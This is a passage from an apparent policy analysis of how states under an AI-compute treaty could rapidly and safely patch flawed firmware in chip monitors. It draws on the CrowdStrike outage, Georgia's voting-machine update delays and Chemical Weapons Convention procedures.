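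CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added that February. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but the program supplied only 20. A settings file could ask for a particular value in each position or use a wildcard, which accepts anything. The mistake then got through every check:

1. The test files used during development had a wildcard in position 21, so the missing value made no difference.
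2. The feature passed a stress test on 5 March, with a test file designed to accept any value.
3. Four settings files released in March and April worked, because none of them used position 21.
4. One of the new entries of 19 July asked for a particular value in position 21. An automatic checker approved it, because the checker also assumed that the program would supply 21 values.
5. Falcon tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

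CrowdStrike relied on the March test, the automatic checker and the four earlier successes instead of running the new file in Falcon. Running it on one test computer would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

The flexHEG proposal suggests approving settings changes with fewer signatures than new code. The crash also weakens the case for this, because a settings change can trigger an unnoticed fault in approved code. Fewer signatures may still be reasonable, but engineers should run every new settings file on a real monitor first. CrowdStrike drew a similar conclusion. Adam Meyers, one of its senior vice presidents, says in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* that the company is "now treating the content updates as code".

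### Why withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers

Computers that connected after the withdrawal got a good file, but many that had already crashed couldn't stay online long enough to download it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them, preferably on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the computer by hand and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

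CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw the file and ten days to get nearly all the computers working again. Treaty monitors could take longer to fix, since they would sit in sealed enclosures inside guarded buildings and people from several governments might have to attend each repair. All the states would lose the monitors' readings in the meantime.

Falcon can now detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to a safe mode, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). A monitor could similarly keep its old firmware until the new version had run properly for a day, and only then advance the counter used for rollback protection. If the new version repeatedly failed to start, the monitor would return to the old one. But an inspected state could cut the power at each start to imitate a failure and keep the flawed old version. The monitor should therefore report any return to old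 firmware in its attestation, and the other states should treat the monitor as unpatched until somebody has examined it.

### The stages CrowdStrike introduced

CrowdStrike now sends new settings files to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups. It waits after each expansion to collect data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance, and withdraws the file if it finds a problem. If the company had stopped the July file after it reached one in a hundred of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

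Customers can now also set different update schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical equipment, or lock their computers to a particular version of the settings. A company that does this bears most of the risk itself, but under a treaty, an inspected state could use the same option to keep a flaw that harms everyone else.

Staged rollouts work best against faults that appear quickly. The SolarWinds backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation, so it would have passed through a series of one-day stages unnoticed. A staged rollout is a good defence against mistakes, but reviewers still have to find deliberately hidden changes before they sign, because the rollout is unlikely to expose them.

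### Georgia's voting machines

Voters in the US state of Georgia make their choices on a touchscreen machine, the Dominion ImageCast X. It prints a sheet listing those choices and a QR code, and a separate scanner counts the votes from the code. Georgia ordered 30,050 ImageCast X machines, according to *Curling v. Raffensperger* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2023).

J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, examined the machines as an expert for voters who were suing the state. The court kept his report secret but later let him share it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

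| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2021 | Halderman files his report with the court. |
| 3 June 2022 | CISA publishes nine vulnerabilities. |
| 16 March 2023 | A federal agency certifies a corrected version, Democracy Suite 5.17. |
| 19 May 2023 | Georgia announces that it will install the new version after the 2024 elections. |
| 5 November 2024 | The presidential election takes place. |
| March 2026 | Georgia's legislators have still provided no money for the update. |

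CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) advised reducing the risks "as soon as possible", but reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. It said an attacker would need physical access to a machine, access to the computers that manage the election, or a way to alter files before officials loaded them.

In *EAC Issues Advisory on Dominion ImageCast X Component*, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies American voting systems, offered to speed up its review of any patch. Certification still came 286 days after CISA's advisory, though that includes the time Dominion needed to prepare the new version. The presidential election was another 600 days away, so preparation and certification together took less than a third of the time between the advisory and the election.

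### The case for waiting and the case against

The Georgia Secretary of State (2023) gave two main reasons for the delay. Updating and testing nearly 45,000 pieces of equipment, including scanners, would take tens of thousands of working hours. No jurisdiction had yet used version 5.17 in an election, so Georgia planned to try it in a few places in 2023. Brad Raffensperger, the Secretary of State, said his critics wanted the state to "irresponsibly move faster". His chief operating officer, Gabriel Sterling, said in Fox 5 Atlanta's *Will Georgia's voting system be secure in 2024?*, "We're not really delaying it, we're doing it in a responsible way." The Georgia Recorder (2023) reported that the State Election Board rejected a petition for a faster update in June 2023.

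Supporters of the delay could also cite MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022). Dominion's lawyers had hired MITRE, a research organization, to assess Halderman's claims, and Fox 5 Atlanta summarized the review as finding the machines secure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes a related argument that an audit like the one Georgia held after the 2020 election would detect the attacks.

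Halderman called the delay astonishing. On the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he argued that it would give adversaries another 18 months to develop attacks on machines with known flaws. The Coalition for Good Governance, one of the groups suing the state, said MITRE had wrongly assumed that existing security measures were sufficient. In January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump had copied the state's voting software in Coffee County with help from local officials. The code later appeared online, according to Fortune (2026), so attackers could study it without visiting a polling station.

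Georgia relied on several protective measures in the meantime. Officials would compare hashes in all 159 counties to confirm that nobody had changed the software, and the state arranged federal inspections of the places where counties stored equipment. The inspections directly address an attacker's need for physical access. The hash comparison is less useful, because a matching hash shows only that a machine is running the approved version, which has the flaws.

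Audits could detect malicious software that altered only the QR codes, because auditors read the printed list of choices. But the state's rules required an audit of just one statewide contest every two years. If the software also altered the printed list, only voters could catch the change, and just 6.5% of them did in a study by Halderman and colleagues that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia cites.

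Georgia had good reason to avoid putting untried software on every machine just before a presidential election. CrowdStrike's update shows how much damage a faulty release can do without any attacker. But the state decided 18 months before the election, which left time for more than a trial. If each of the 45,000 pieces of equipment took an hour, which fits the state's estimate, the average county would need about 283 hours of work, or less than two weeks for four people. Testing, training and the 2023 local elections would add to that, and large counties would need longer. Still, the labour doesn't explain such a long delay. A successful trial in 2023 could have led to installation in more counties before the primaries.

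### What happened after the 2024 election

The reason for waiting no longer applied, but installing the fix still required money. Raffensperger asked for $15 million to update the software, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That is about $330 for each of the 45,000 pieces of equipment. Fortune reported that legislators had provided none of it by March 2026, three years after certification.

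Meanwhile, a law Georgia passed in 2024 banned the use of QR codes for counting votes from 1 July 2026, but the state didn't replace the machines in time. In April 2026 Votebeat (2026) judged that nobody could realistically design, certify and install a new system before the November elections. The Georgia State Election Board's *Guidance and Authorization for Emergency Paper Ballot Procedures* (2026) set out a fallback. On 25 June the governor signed a law postponing the ban (Ballotpedia, *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline, establishing automatic hand recounts*), so the QR codes stayed for the midterm elections (ABC News, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*).

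The federal agency that certified the fix couldn't make Georgia install it. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2024) told Congress that its certifications don't expire and that it has no authority over machines already in use. It can withdraw a certification, but treats this as a last resort because it would disrupt states and voters. Georgia's flawed version therefore kept the certification it had received in January 2019.

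Georgia had no obvious interest in keeping the flaws, yet the delay lasted years. An inspected state that benefited from a flaw could give the same reasons for waiting.

### A staged rollout for treaty monitors

A treaty could avoid both mistakes by setting the stages of an update and their deadlines in advance. Engineers would first install the signed update on a test group of monitors at the joint technical office, attached to AI chips running known workloads. They would then install it on a small sample of monitors in every state, because differences in buildings, power supplies and chips can reveal faults that tests at the office missed. If the sample worked, they would update the remaining monitors.

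The sample's size determines which faults it can reveal. A fault like CrowdStrike's would appear on almost any device, but a rarer one needs more devices to show itself. If a fault affects a share f of monitors at random, a sample of n monitors includes at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A sample of 46 would therefore have a 91% chance of revealing a fault that affects one monitor in 20, but a 37% chance of revealing a fault that affects one in 100. Engineers could raise these chances by using more monitors, but a bad update would then disable more of them.

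The states should also agree beforehand on what would stop the rollout, because they would otherwise argue about it while the flaw remained open. Reasonable conditions include:

- a monitor in the test group crashes or fails to restart
- monitors in at least two states fail in the same way
- a patched monitor miscounts a known workload
- a state supplies a test showing that the update creates a new flaw.

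A failure in a single state shouldn't automatically stop the rollout, because an inspected state could damage its own monitor to keep the old firmware everywhere. But the failure might be genuine and depend on something found only in that state. Inspectors should examine the monitor within a day or two, and installation could continue elsewhere in the meantime.

### Which states go first

Each stage leaves some monitors on flawed firmware, so rival governments will care about the order. Updating last is an advantage if the flaw lets states falsify readings, but a danger if it leaks their secrets. Updating first is also risky, because the first state loses its monitoring, or perhaps the use of its chips, if the update is faulty.

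Choosing monitors at random would stop governments from bargaining over the order and keep an inspected state from offering monitors in an idle building first and the important ones last. Delegates at the technical office could draw numbered balls once the fix was ready, so nobody would know the order in advance.

A single draw across all states could still produce an uneven result. Suppose state A has 400 monitors, D has 50 and G has 10, and engineers choose 10% of the total at random. There is about a 35% chance that they choose none of G's monitors. Drawing separately within each state solves this, but the treaty must then define an equal share.

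| State | Monitors | Patched with ten per state | Patched with 10% per state | Unpatched with 10% per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 10 | 40 | 360 |
| D | 50 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| G | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Taking ten monitors from each state would expose all of G's monitoring to a faulty update but only 2.5% of A's. Taking the same percentage from each state would spread that risk more fairly, but it wouldn't equalize the opportunity to cheat. If a forbidden training run needs the chips watched by 50 monitors, D could no longer hide one once the sample is patched, while A could still hide several. A could hide at least one until engineers had patched more than 350 of its monitors.

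No choice of sample is fair in both respects. Equal percentages are the better rule, since the sample is meant to find faults and should last only a day or two. States could then prioritize the remaining monitors according to the flaw. Technicians should begin with the largest groups of chips if the flaw allows readings to be falsified, and with the most sensitive sites if it leaks secrets, although a government may not want to reveal which sites those are.

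Even with random selection, the inspected state will know which of its monitors still have the flaw and could move a forbidden run to the chips those monitors cover. Short rollout stages and inspectors at the unpatched sites reduce this risk.

The states could also load the fix on every monitor and then activate it everywhere at once, so that no state would gain by updating last. But if technicians needed 45 days to load the fix at a steady pace, it would sit inactive on each monitor for an average of about 22 days. Simultaneous activation is worth the delay if loading takes a few days, but not if it takes weeks.

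### Deadlines built into attestation

The schedule needs a deadline that the inspected state can't postpone the way Georgia's legislators did. Intel's attestation system for its processors is a useful model. These processors can run programs in protected memory and attest to the versions of the firmware and other components that protect it. Anyone relying on an attestation checks it against data that Intel publishes. After fixing a security flaw, Intel gives owners a grace period to install the fix, then changes the data so that checks on unpatched processors return an "out of date" result. An unpatched processor keeps working, and whoever relies on its attestation decides whether to accept the result. Cautious users can apply the stricter data before the grace period ends.

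Under a treaty, the other states could accept readings from the old firmware as evidence of compliance until the deadline and reject them afterwards. The inspected state would then have to install the fix or admit inspectors. No government would need to vote on whether the delay was justified, and no AI chips would have to shut down. Where the monitors themselves enforce the rules, chips would still have to shut down when an update's limited lifetime ends, as in the flexHEG design.

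All states should have the same deadline, with a grace period long enough for the last monitors in the schedule. If one of the agreed faults halts the rollout, the countdown should pause so that no state has to choose between installing a broken update and losing credit for its readings. Any other extension should require signatures from several approvers and last only a few days.

### Waiting on purpose

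Some software users now delay installing new releases even when nothing appears to be wrong. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies, where one participant described waiting between a day and several weeks before applying a supplier's update, so that the supplier has time to correct a bad release. The programming tool pnpm has a setting that rejects any release younger than a chosen age.

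How long users should wait before installing a release depends on how long a bad one takes to discover. Waiting one day would have avoided CrowdStrike's faulty file. Users would have needed to wait about five weeks to avoid the XZ Utils backdoor, and more than eight months to avoid the one in SolarWinds' product. Very few users could leave security fixes uninstalled for that long, especially since attackers may start exploiting a flaw within days of a fix's release.

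A waiting period also helps only if somebody else installs the update first. Companies can usually count on less cautious customers to do that, but seven governments might all wait for one another. The test group could run a routine treaty update for several weeks before the sample received it. For an urgent fix, the wait should be only a day or two, which is enough to catch an immediate crash.

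## A worked emergency procedure for treaty firmware

Governments that write an AI treaty will have to decide how many of them must sign an urgent fix, how long they can spend reviewing it, and who watches the chips in the meantime. The seven-state example can show how these decisions affect one another. Assume this time that ordinary updates need all seven signatures, as in flexHEG's basic configuration, and that the states are considering requiring only five in emergencies. Every probability, harm, cost and signing time in the example is invented.

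### How long five or seven signatures take

Suppose each state takes five days on average to sign a genuine fix, and the states work independently. Suppose also that their signing times follow an exponential distribution, so a state that hasn't signed yet is just as likely to sign tomorrow as it was on the first day. With seven states reviewing, the first signature takes an average of 5/7 of a day to arrive. The next takes another 5/6 of a day, because six states remain, and the waits get longer as fewer states are left:

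- Five signatures: 5 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 5.5 days
- Seven signatures: 5 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 13.0 days

The last two signatures take longer than the first five combined. Some reviewers in this model sign within the first few hours, which real reviewers couldn't do. But a minimum of two days' work per state would add only two days to each total.

Some states may never sign. If each of the seven independently has a 5% chance of blocking the fix, all seven sign with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If five signatures are enough, the fix is blocked only when at least three states refuse, so it is approved 99.6% of the time.

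### Governments that block together

That 99.6% is too optimistic because states' political decisions to block a patch aren't independent. A flaw that helps one state hide a training run may also help its allies, and allies often act together anyway. For example, according to the peace research institute SIPRI, China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela issued a joint statement in June 2018 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons.

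Suppose A, B, C and F are allies, D and E are their rivals, and G belongs to neither group. If each group always decides as one, there are only three independent decisions. If each decision has a 5% chance of being a refusal, a unanimity rule approves the patch 86% of the time and a five-of-seven rule 95%. Unanimity does better than it would with seven independent decisions because fewer decisions can go wrong, but five-of-seven does worse because a single refusal by the allies removes four signatures.

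The 5% figure is also too low for the hardest case, where a state is exploiting the flaw and will almost certainly block the fix. If it does, a unanimity rule fails. A five-of-seven rule still succeeds 97% of the time if the other six states decide independently, but it also fails if the exploiter is one of the four allies and the other three follow its lead.

### How long to review a fix

A formula can put numbers on the trade-off between leaving a flaw open and missing a smuggled change. If the review lasts T days, the expected cost is

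Cost(T) = aLT + sM·exp(−T/τ)

where

- a is the chance of an attack on the flaw each day, and L is the harm it does
- s is the chance that the fix contains a smuggled change, and M is the harm that change does if nobody finds it
- τ is the time scale of detection. After τ days of review, a smuggled change has a 37% chance of still being hidden.

One more day of review costs aL and saves (sM/τ)·exp(−T/τ). The best window is the one at which the two are equal:

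T* = τ ln(sM / (aLτ))

If the result is negative, even the first day of review does more harm than it prevents, so the best window is zero. With a = 0.02, L = 10, s = 0.05, M = 100 and τ = 5, the best window is 5 × ln 5, or 8.0 days.

| Review window | Cost of attacks | Cost of smuggled changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 days | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 8 days | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
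| 14 days | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 30 days | 6.0 | 0.01 | 6.0 |

The formula counts every attack. If only the first one did any harm, the 30-day total would drop to about 4.6, which is still much worse than the eight-day total.

If attacks become twice as likely, the best window shrinks to 4.6 days. It also shrinks to 4.6 days if half of all smuggled changes are too well hidden for any review to find, because extra days of review can then catch only the other half. Installation time doesn't change the best window, because it adds the same risk however long the review was.

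States would also disagree about the inputs. A government whose secrets are leaking might set L at 40 and want a review of about one day, while one that cares little about the flaw might set L at 2 and want 16 days. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams use utility theory to work out when large organizations should patch, weighing confidentiality against availability. An organization can choose its own priorities, but seven governments would have to agree on a window before they knew which of them the next flaw would hurt.

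### When an expiry date makes a quick patch safer

Suppose M is 100 because a smuggled change would stay in the monitors for 150 days, doing the same harm each day. A provisional patch that expires after 30 days would cut M to 20. The first day of review would then add 0.2 in harm from attacks and prevent at most 0.2 in harm from a smuggled change, so the best review window is zero days. The states could install the patch immediately and review it afterwards.

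This works only if the harm builds up over time. A smuggled change that sends out an inspected state's secrets may do so within hours, and removing it 30 days later doesn't undo the leak. A change that replaces the approvers' keys is also permanent, because whoever holds the new keys can sign the next update. M stays at 100 in both cases, and the best window is still eight days.

An easy fast path also raises s. A government that wants to smuggle in a change will choose the route with the least review, and may plant a flaw or exaggerate one to open that route. If s doubles to 0.1, the best window for an expiring patch rises from zero to 3.5 days. If s reaches 0.25, the window is eight days again, and the expiry date saves no time. A treaty should therefore set a minimum review of perhaps three days even for a patch that expires.

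### What system administrators do

Computer administrators face a milder version of this choice. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues compare the risk of installing a bad patch, which falls as other people try it, with the risk of a break-in, which rises as attackers learn about the flaw. They advise patching when the two expected costs are equal.

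Beattie and colleagues also checked 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the 20 problems became known within 17.5 days. Since few administrators can estimate their own risk of a break-in, Beattie and colleagues suggest waiting either 10 or 30 days to install a patch, when the curve of resolved problems levels off.

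Total risk is lowest when one risk rises as fast as the other falls. This generally isn't the point where the two risks cross, although Beattie and colleagues say it is. In the treaty example, the two risks are equal after 6.6 days, but their total is lowest after 8.0. Using the crossing point adds less than 2% to the total risk.

The 10- and 30-day figures don't transfer well to a treaty, because they depend on thousands of other users installing the patch first and account only for accidental defects. The study also leaves out turning the vulnerable service off, on the grounds that anyone who can do without the service probably shouldn't be running it. Treaty states can do without a monitor for a while if inspectors take its place. The 18% figure is old but more useful, since it suggests that some urgent treaty fixes will need a second fix.

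### The procedure day by day

The following procedure starts with the same flaw as the original timeline, found on 1 March.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher finds the flaw. |
| 4 March | The report reaches the joint technical office. |
| 5 March | Engineers from rival states reproduce the flaw, and the office declares an emergency. |
| 7 March | Substitute monitoring is in place at every affected site. |
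| 15 March | All seven approvers receive the fix. |
| 21 March | The fifth signature arrives. The fix becomes a provisional patch. |
| 22 March | Technicians start installing it, beginning with the test group. |
| 20 April | The patch expires unless the approvers have ratified it. |
| 6 May | The last monitor runs the fix. |

This process takes 66 days, down from 90 in the original. But the states stop relying on the faulty monitors after six days, which matters more than the 24 days saved. If the flaw leaks secrets and the site has cut the connection they leak through, the exposure window also ends early.

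### Declaring an emergency

The office should declare an emergency only after engineers from at least two rival groups have exploited the flaw on a test monitor, or have shown that a monitor in service is sending impossible readings. This prevents a government from opening the fast path just by claiming to have found a problem. Some governments will learn of the flaw from this demonstration before others do, so protective measures should follow within hours. Two approvers from rival groups should also be able to declare an emergency on the same evidence, in case someone has captured the office.

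Inspections shouldn't have to wait for this proof. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, when a monitoring system shows an anomaly, the OPCW's staff must immediately determine whether the equipment has failed or something has happened at the site. If they can't tell, they must establish the facts at once, by inspecting the site if necessary. A firmware treaty could likewise allow an inspection after an unexplained reading, but require a demonstrated flaw before anyone uses the emergency route for new code.

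### Monitoring without the device

Substitute monitoring should start as soon as the office declares an emergency. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires an inspected state to report immediately any event that may affect installed monitoring instruments. The state must work with the OPCW's staff to restore the system and, if necessary, set up "interim measures" as soon as possible. The principle is right, but "as soon as possible" is too vague for a government that benefits from delay. A firmware treaty should set a deadline, such as 48 hours.

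Even 48 hours is short if inspectors have to cross an ocean, and the convention requires at least 24 hours' notice before most inspection teams arrive. States could station a few inspectors in each country permanently, or install sealed cameras and power meters that stay off until an emergency. Off switches for individual features could also carry all seven signatures in advance, so that the office could disable a feature without a vote.

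Inspectors can limit what a cheat could do even though they can't see what a chip is computing. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes continuous checks on who enters a data centre, which devices they touch and how the monitoring equipment is wired. The paper also describes filling a machine's memory and disks with random data, then asking for random pieces of it to confirm nothing else is stored there. After a gap in monitoring, this could erase a half-finished forbidden model, though not a copy hidden elsewhere. Wiping the disks would take hours, and engineers have only begun to test the method.

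The review model gives a rough idea of what inspectors are worth. Suppose they cost 0.1 a day and cut the daily chance of a successful attack from 0.02 to 0.005. For a provisional patch with s = 0.1, the best window grows from 3.5 days to 4.9, and total cost falls from 1.7 to 1.5. The saving is larger during the 45 days of installation. If technicians work at a steady pace and inspectors leave each site once it has the fix, those 45 days cost 3.4 with inspectors and 4.5 without.

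### What an emergency fix may change

The device itself should restrict what an emergency fix can touch, because it can't check why somebody wrote a line of code. A small, fixed program inside the monitor would compare the update with a list of permitted areas before installing it. The fast path could replace the part of the firmware that reads incoming messages, for example, but it could never change

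- the list of approvers, their keys or the number of signatures required
- the clock, the expiry rules or the counter used for rollback protection
- the monitor's own signing key
- the types of data that the monitor may send out.

The first restriction keeps an emergency fix from taking control of later updates, and the last helps keep it from leaking secrets. Expiry can't undo either harm, so the restrictions are what justify a short review.

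The device would enforce a rule about future firmware, and Aarne and Petrie warn that such rules are technically difficult. They doubt that anyone could write a precise enough rule against, say, favouring particular states. A list of forbidden memory areas is much easier to write, though the designers would have to separate the firmware into parts from the start. Even with the list, a permitted change could do harm. A fix to the message reader could still discard the status messages of large clusters, so reviewers would have to check for that themselves.

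Some flaws will be in the forbidden areas. Fixes for these have to go through the ordinary process, however long it takes, while substitute monitoring continues.

### Who signs

An emergency fix should need five of the seven signatures, including at least one from each rival group. If any five were enough, A, B, C, F and G could install a change that neither D nor E had reviewed.

This condition adds almost no time. When the states sign in random order, the first five leave out both D and E only one time in 21. In that case, the next signature has to come from one of them, which takes another 2.5 days on average. The overall average rises from 5.5 days to 5.6, not far from the best window's 4.9.

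Requiring both groups to approve does make political blocking easier. If each group decides as one and has a 5% chance of blocking, the fix passes 90% of the time instead of 95%. That is a reasonable tradeoff, since D and E would be unlikely to join a treaty that let their rivals rewrite the monitors' firmware without them.

Five states could still sign the patch and outvote the only state that had found a real problem. Kinkelin and colleagues raise this objection to majority voting in general. They propose sending a dissenting reviewer's reasons to all the reviewers and asking them to decide again, then meeting in person if that fails. They would also confirm reviewers' answers through another channel, in case an attacker controls a reviewer's computer.

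If a state objects to a patch and supplies a test that the others can run, the treaty could pause approval for 24 hours while each of them runs it. States should withhold their signatures until the minimum review and any such pause are over, because a monitor will accept a valid signature even if the government that made it has since changed its mind.

### Removing a patch that the states reject

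If the full review finds something wrong with the provisional patch, the monitors have to stop running it. But rollback protection keeps them from returning to the old firmware, which has the original flaw anyway.

The pre-signed fallback suggested earlier solves both problems. Suppose the flawed firmware is version 41 and the provisional patch is version 42. The approvers also sign version 43, which is the old code with the faulty feature turned off. If the patch expires or the states reject it, the monitor installs version 43. The version number only goes up, so rollback protection still works.

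If the flaw is in the readings, version 43 stops sending those readings and the inspectors stay. If the device also enforces limits on the chips, version 43 has to keep those limits or stop the chips. Otherwise a state could remove the limits on its chips by letting the patch expire.

When the states ratify the patch, they send each monitor a short signed message that makes the patch permanent and cancels version 43. Without the cancellation, an inspected state could install version 43 a year later to turn the feature off. Technicians don't need to return to deliver the message. They install the ratified version directly on monitors they reach after 20 April.

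The fallback also removes the main reason to block ratification in bad faith. A state that refuses to ratify loses the flaw it wanted to keep, and it gets inspectors in its data centre and a monitor with fewer features. But its refusal also brings inspectors into the other six states' data centres, so it would still have some leverage over them. The states could renew the patch once, for 30 days, with the same five signatures while they settle the dispute. They shouldn't allow further renewals, because emergency powers tend to become permanent, as Elem and Talmon describe.

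### Ratification by silence

Ratification needs the consent of all seven states. Getting it took 13 days in the simple model and could take much longer. Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless a state objects by a deadline, so slow governments would not delay ratification past that date.

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a no-objection procedure for administrative and technical changes to the treaty's annexes. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends a change, the change passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to the full conference of members. Approved changes normally take effect after a further 180 days. The article excludes some sections from this procedure, including parts of the annex on confidentiality. A firmware treaty could copy this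 approach with shorter deadlines and have the device enforce a list of what emergency patches can't change.

A serious political dispute arose under the procedure in 2019. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of chemicals after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The Executive Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, according to the decision text published by the Government of Canada. Russia objected after about 85 of its 90 days, on 9 April according to CBW Events (2019) or 10 April according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (2019).

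Burundi objected on 9 April to a competing Russian proposal, so both proposals went to the conference in late November. The shared date suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Russia dropped its opposition after other states accepted its proposal for additional chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference approved the Novichok listing without a vote. Fox News quotes the OPCW's head as saying that members had never updated the list before.

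A silence procedure, like the Open Skies rule, stops governments from delaying a patch by responding slowly, but any government can still veto it by objecting. If each of seven states independently has a 5% chance of objecting, a proposal passes only about 70% of the time, though everyone knows when the decision will come. A state can also wait until the last week and then ask for something in return for its consent. For a 30-day provisional patch, the treaty should require states to submit any objections, with technical reasons, by day 20, so that they have ten days to resolve them.

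It is also hard for a monitor to treat silence as approval, because it can count signatures but not the absence of an objection. Signing devices like flexHEG's could sign the ratification message at the deadline unless their governments told them not to. Each device should do this only if its government has confirmed that it received the proposal, in case somebody has cut off the government's communications. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have ten days to acknowledge a recommendation, but one day would be enough for a firmware patch.

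### Checking the old readings again

Once the fix works, the states still have to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw. They should re-examine every reading taken since the flawed code entered service, because someone may have found the flaw before the researcher did.

Cankaya's design would make this possible without giving away secrets. Recorders in the data centre send the other states only hashes of the data that passes through, and the inspected state keeps the data itself. The other states can later pick hashes at random, and the inspected state must then enter the matching data into isolated computers on its own premises. These computers rerun the work and report only whether it followed the rules. If data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the state fails the check.

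Because the records remain, the states can rerun old checks with corrected software. Suppose 1% of the jobs on A's chips broke the rules while the flaw was open. A random sample of 300 jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those. If only 0.1% broke the rules, the chance would be 26%, so detecting a small violation would require a much larger sample.

This works if the flaw was in the software that judged the data. If the flaw was in the recorder, the hashes may match false data, and the states would need separate evidence, such as power records or a second recorder of a different design. Cankaya would make the recorders so simple that nobody can reprogram them, which should leave fewer flaws. But states couldn't patch such a recorder, so they would have to replace it if they found a flaw.

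The inspected state also has to keep its data long enough. The Orchard flaw in Zcash went unnoticed for four years, but storing that much of a data centre's traffic could be expensive. A treaty might therefore require full records for a year and a smaller random selection after that.

A failed check can also have an innocent cause, such as a software error, and a cheating state would claim one. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on increasingly detailed investigative steps. The prospect of a later check should discourage governments from exploiting a flaw, because a state that uses one in March can't know what better software will find in its records in June.

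### The four kinds of flaw

The table compares the full procedure with two simpler ones. Under unanimity alone, the faulty monitors keep running until all seven states have signed a fix. Under a pause alone, the states turn the faulty monitors off and send nobody to replace them.

| Flaw | Unanimity alone | Pause alone | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspected state can falsify readings | The state using the flaw can block the fix. | The false readings stop, but nobody watches the chips. | Inspectors replace the readings, and the other states can approve a fix. |
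| An outsider can disable or imitate the monitor | The fix probably passes, but slowly. | The attacker gets the gap in monitoring it wanted. | The site cuts the outside connection, and inspectors cover the gap. |
| The monitor leaks the inspected state's secrets | States that are reading the secrets can stall. | The leak stops, but the other states lose their readings. | The leak stops, inspectors arrive, and reviewers can take longer. |
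| The signing system is faulty | Signatures may be forged. | The chips run unwatched during a long repair. | Inspectors stay while engineers replace parts by hand. |

The procedure improves most on a unanimity rule when the flaw lets a state falsify readings, because that state can no longer block the patch alone. It can still block the patch with enough allies, but then inspectors remain in its data centres and the other states don't accept its readings.

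Requiring unanimous approval might be good enough when the attack comes from outside. Nearly all the states want the fix, so the emergency procedure mainly saves the week or so it takes to get the last two signatures.

A leak calls for a slower patch than the other two. Once the site has disconnected the monitor, an attacker can't collect any more secrets, so the only drawback of a longer review is the time inspectors lose. A bad fix could open a new leak as soon as somebody reconnected the monitor, and expiry wouldn't undo the damage. So the inspected state should get the full eight days or more if it asks for them, and any change to the code that handles its data should require its approval.

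When the signing system is faulty, states can't use the emergency route for new code because someone could forge a patch. They can use only the physical half of the procedure, in which inspectors watch the site while engineers from rival groups replace the affected parts together and install the new keys in front of one another. This could take months, since states A, D and G alone have 460 monitors, so a treaty needs enough inspectors for a long emergency.
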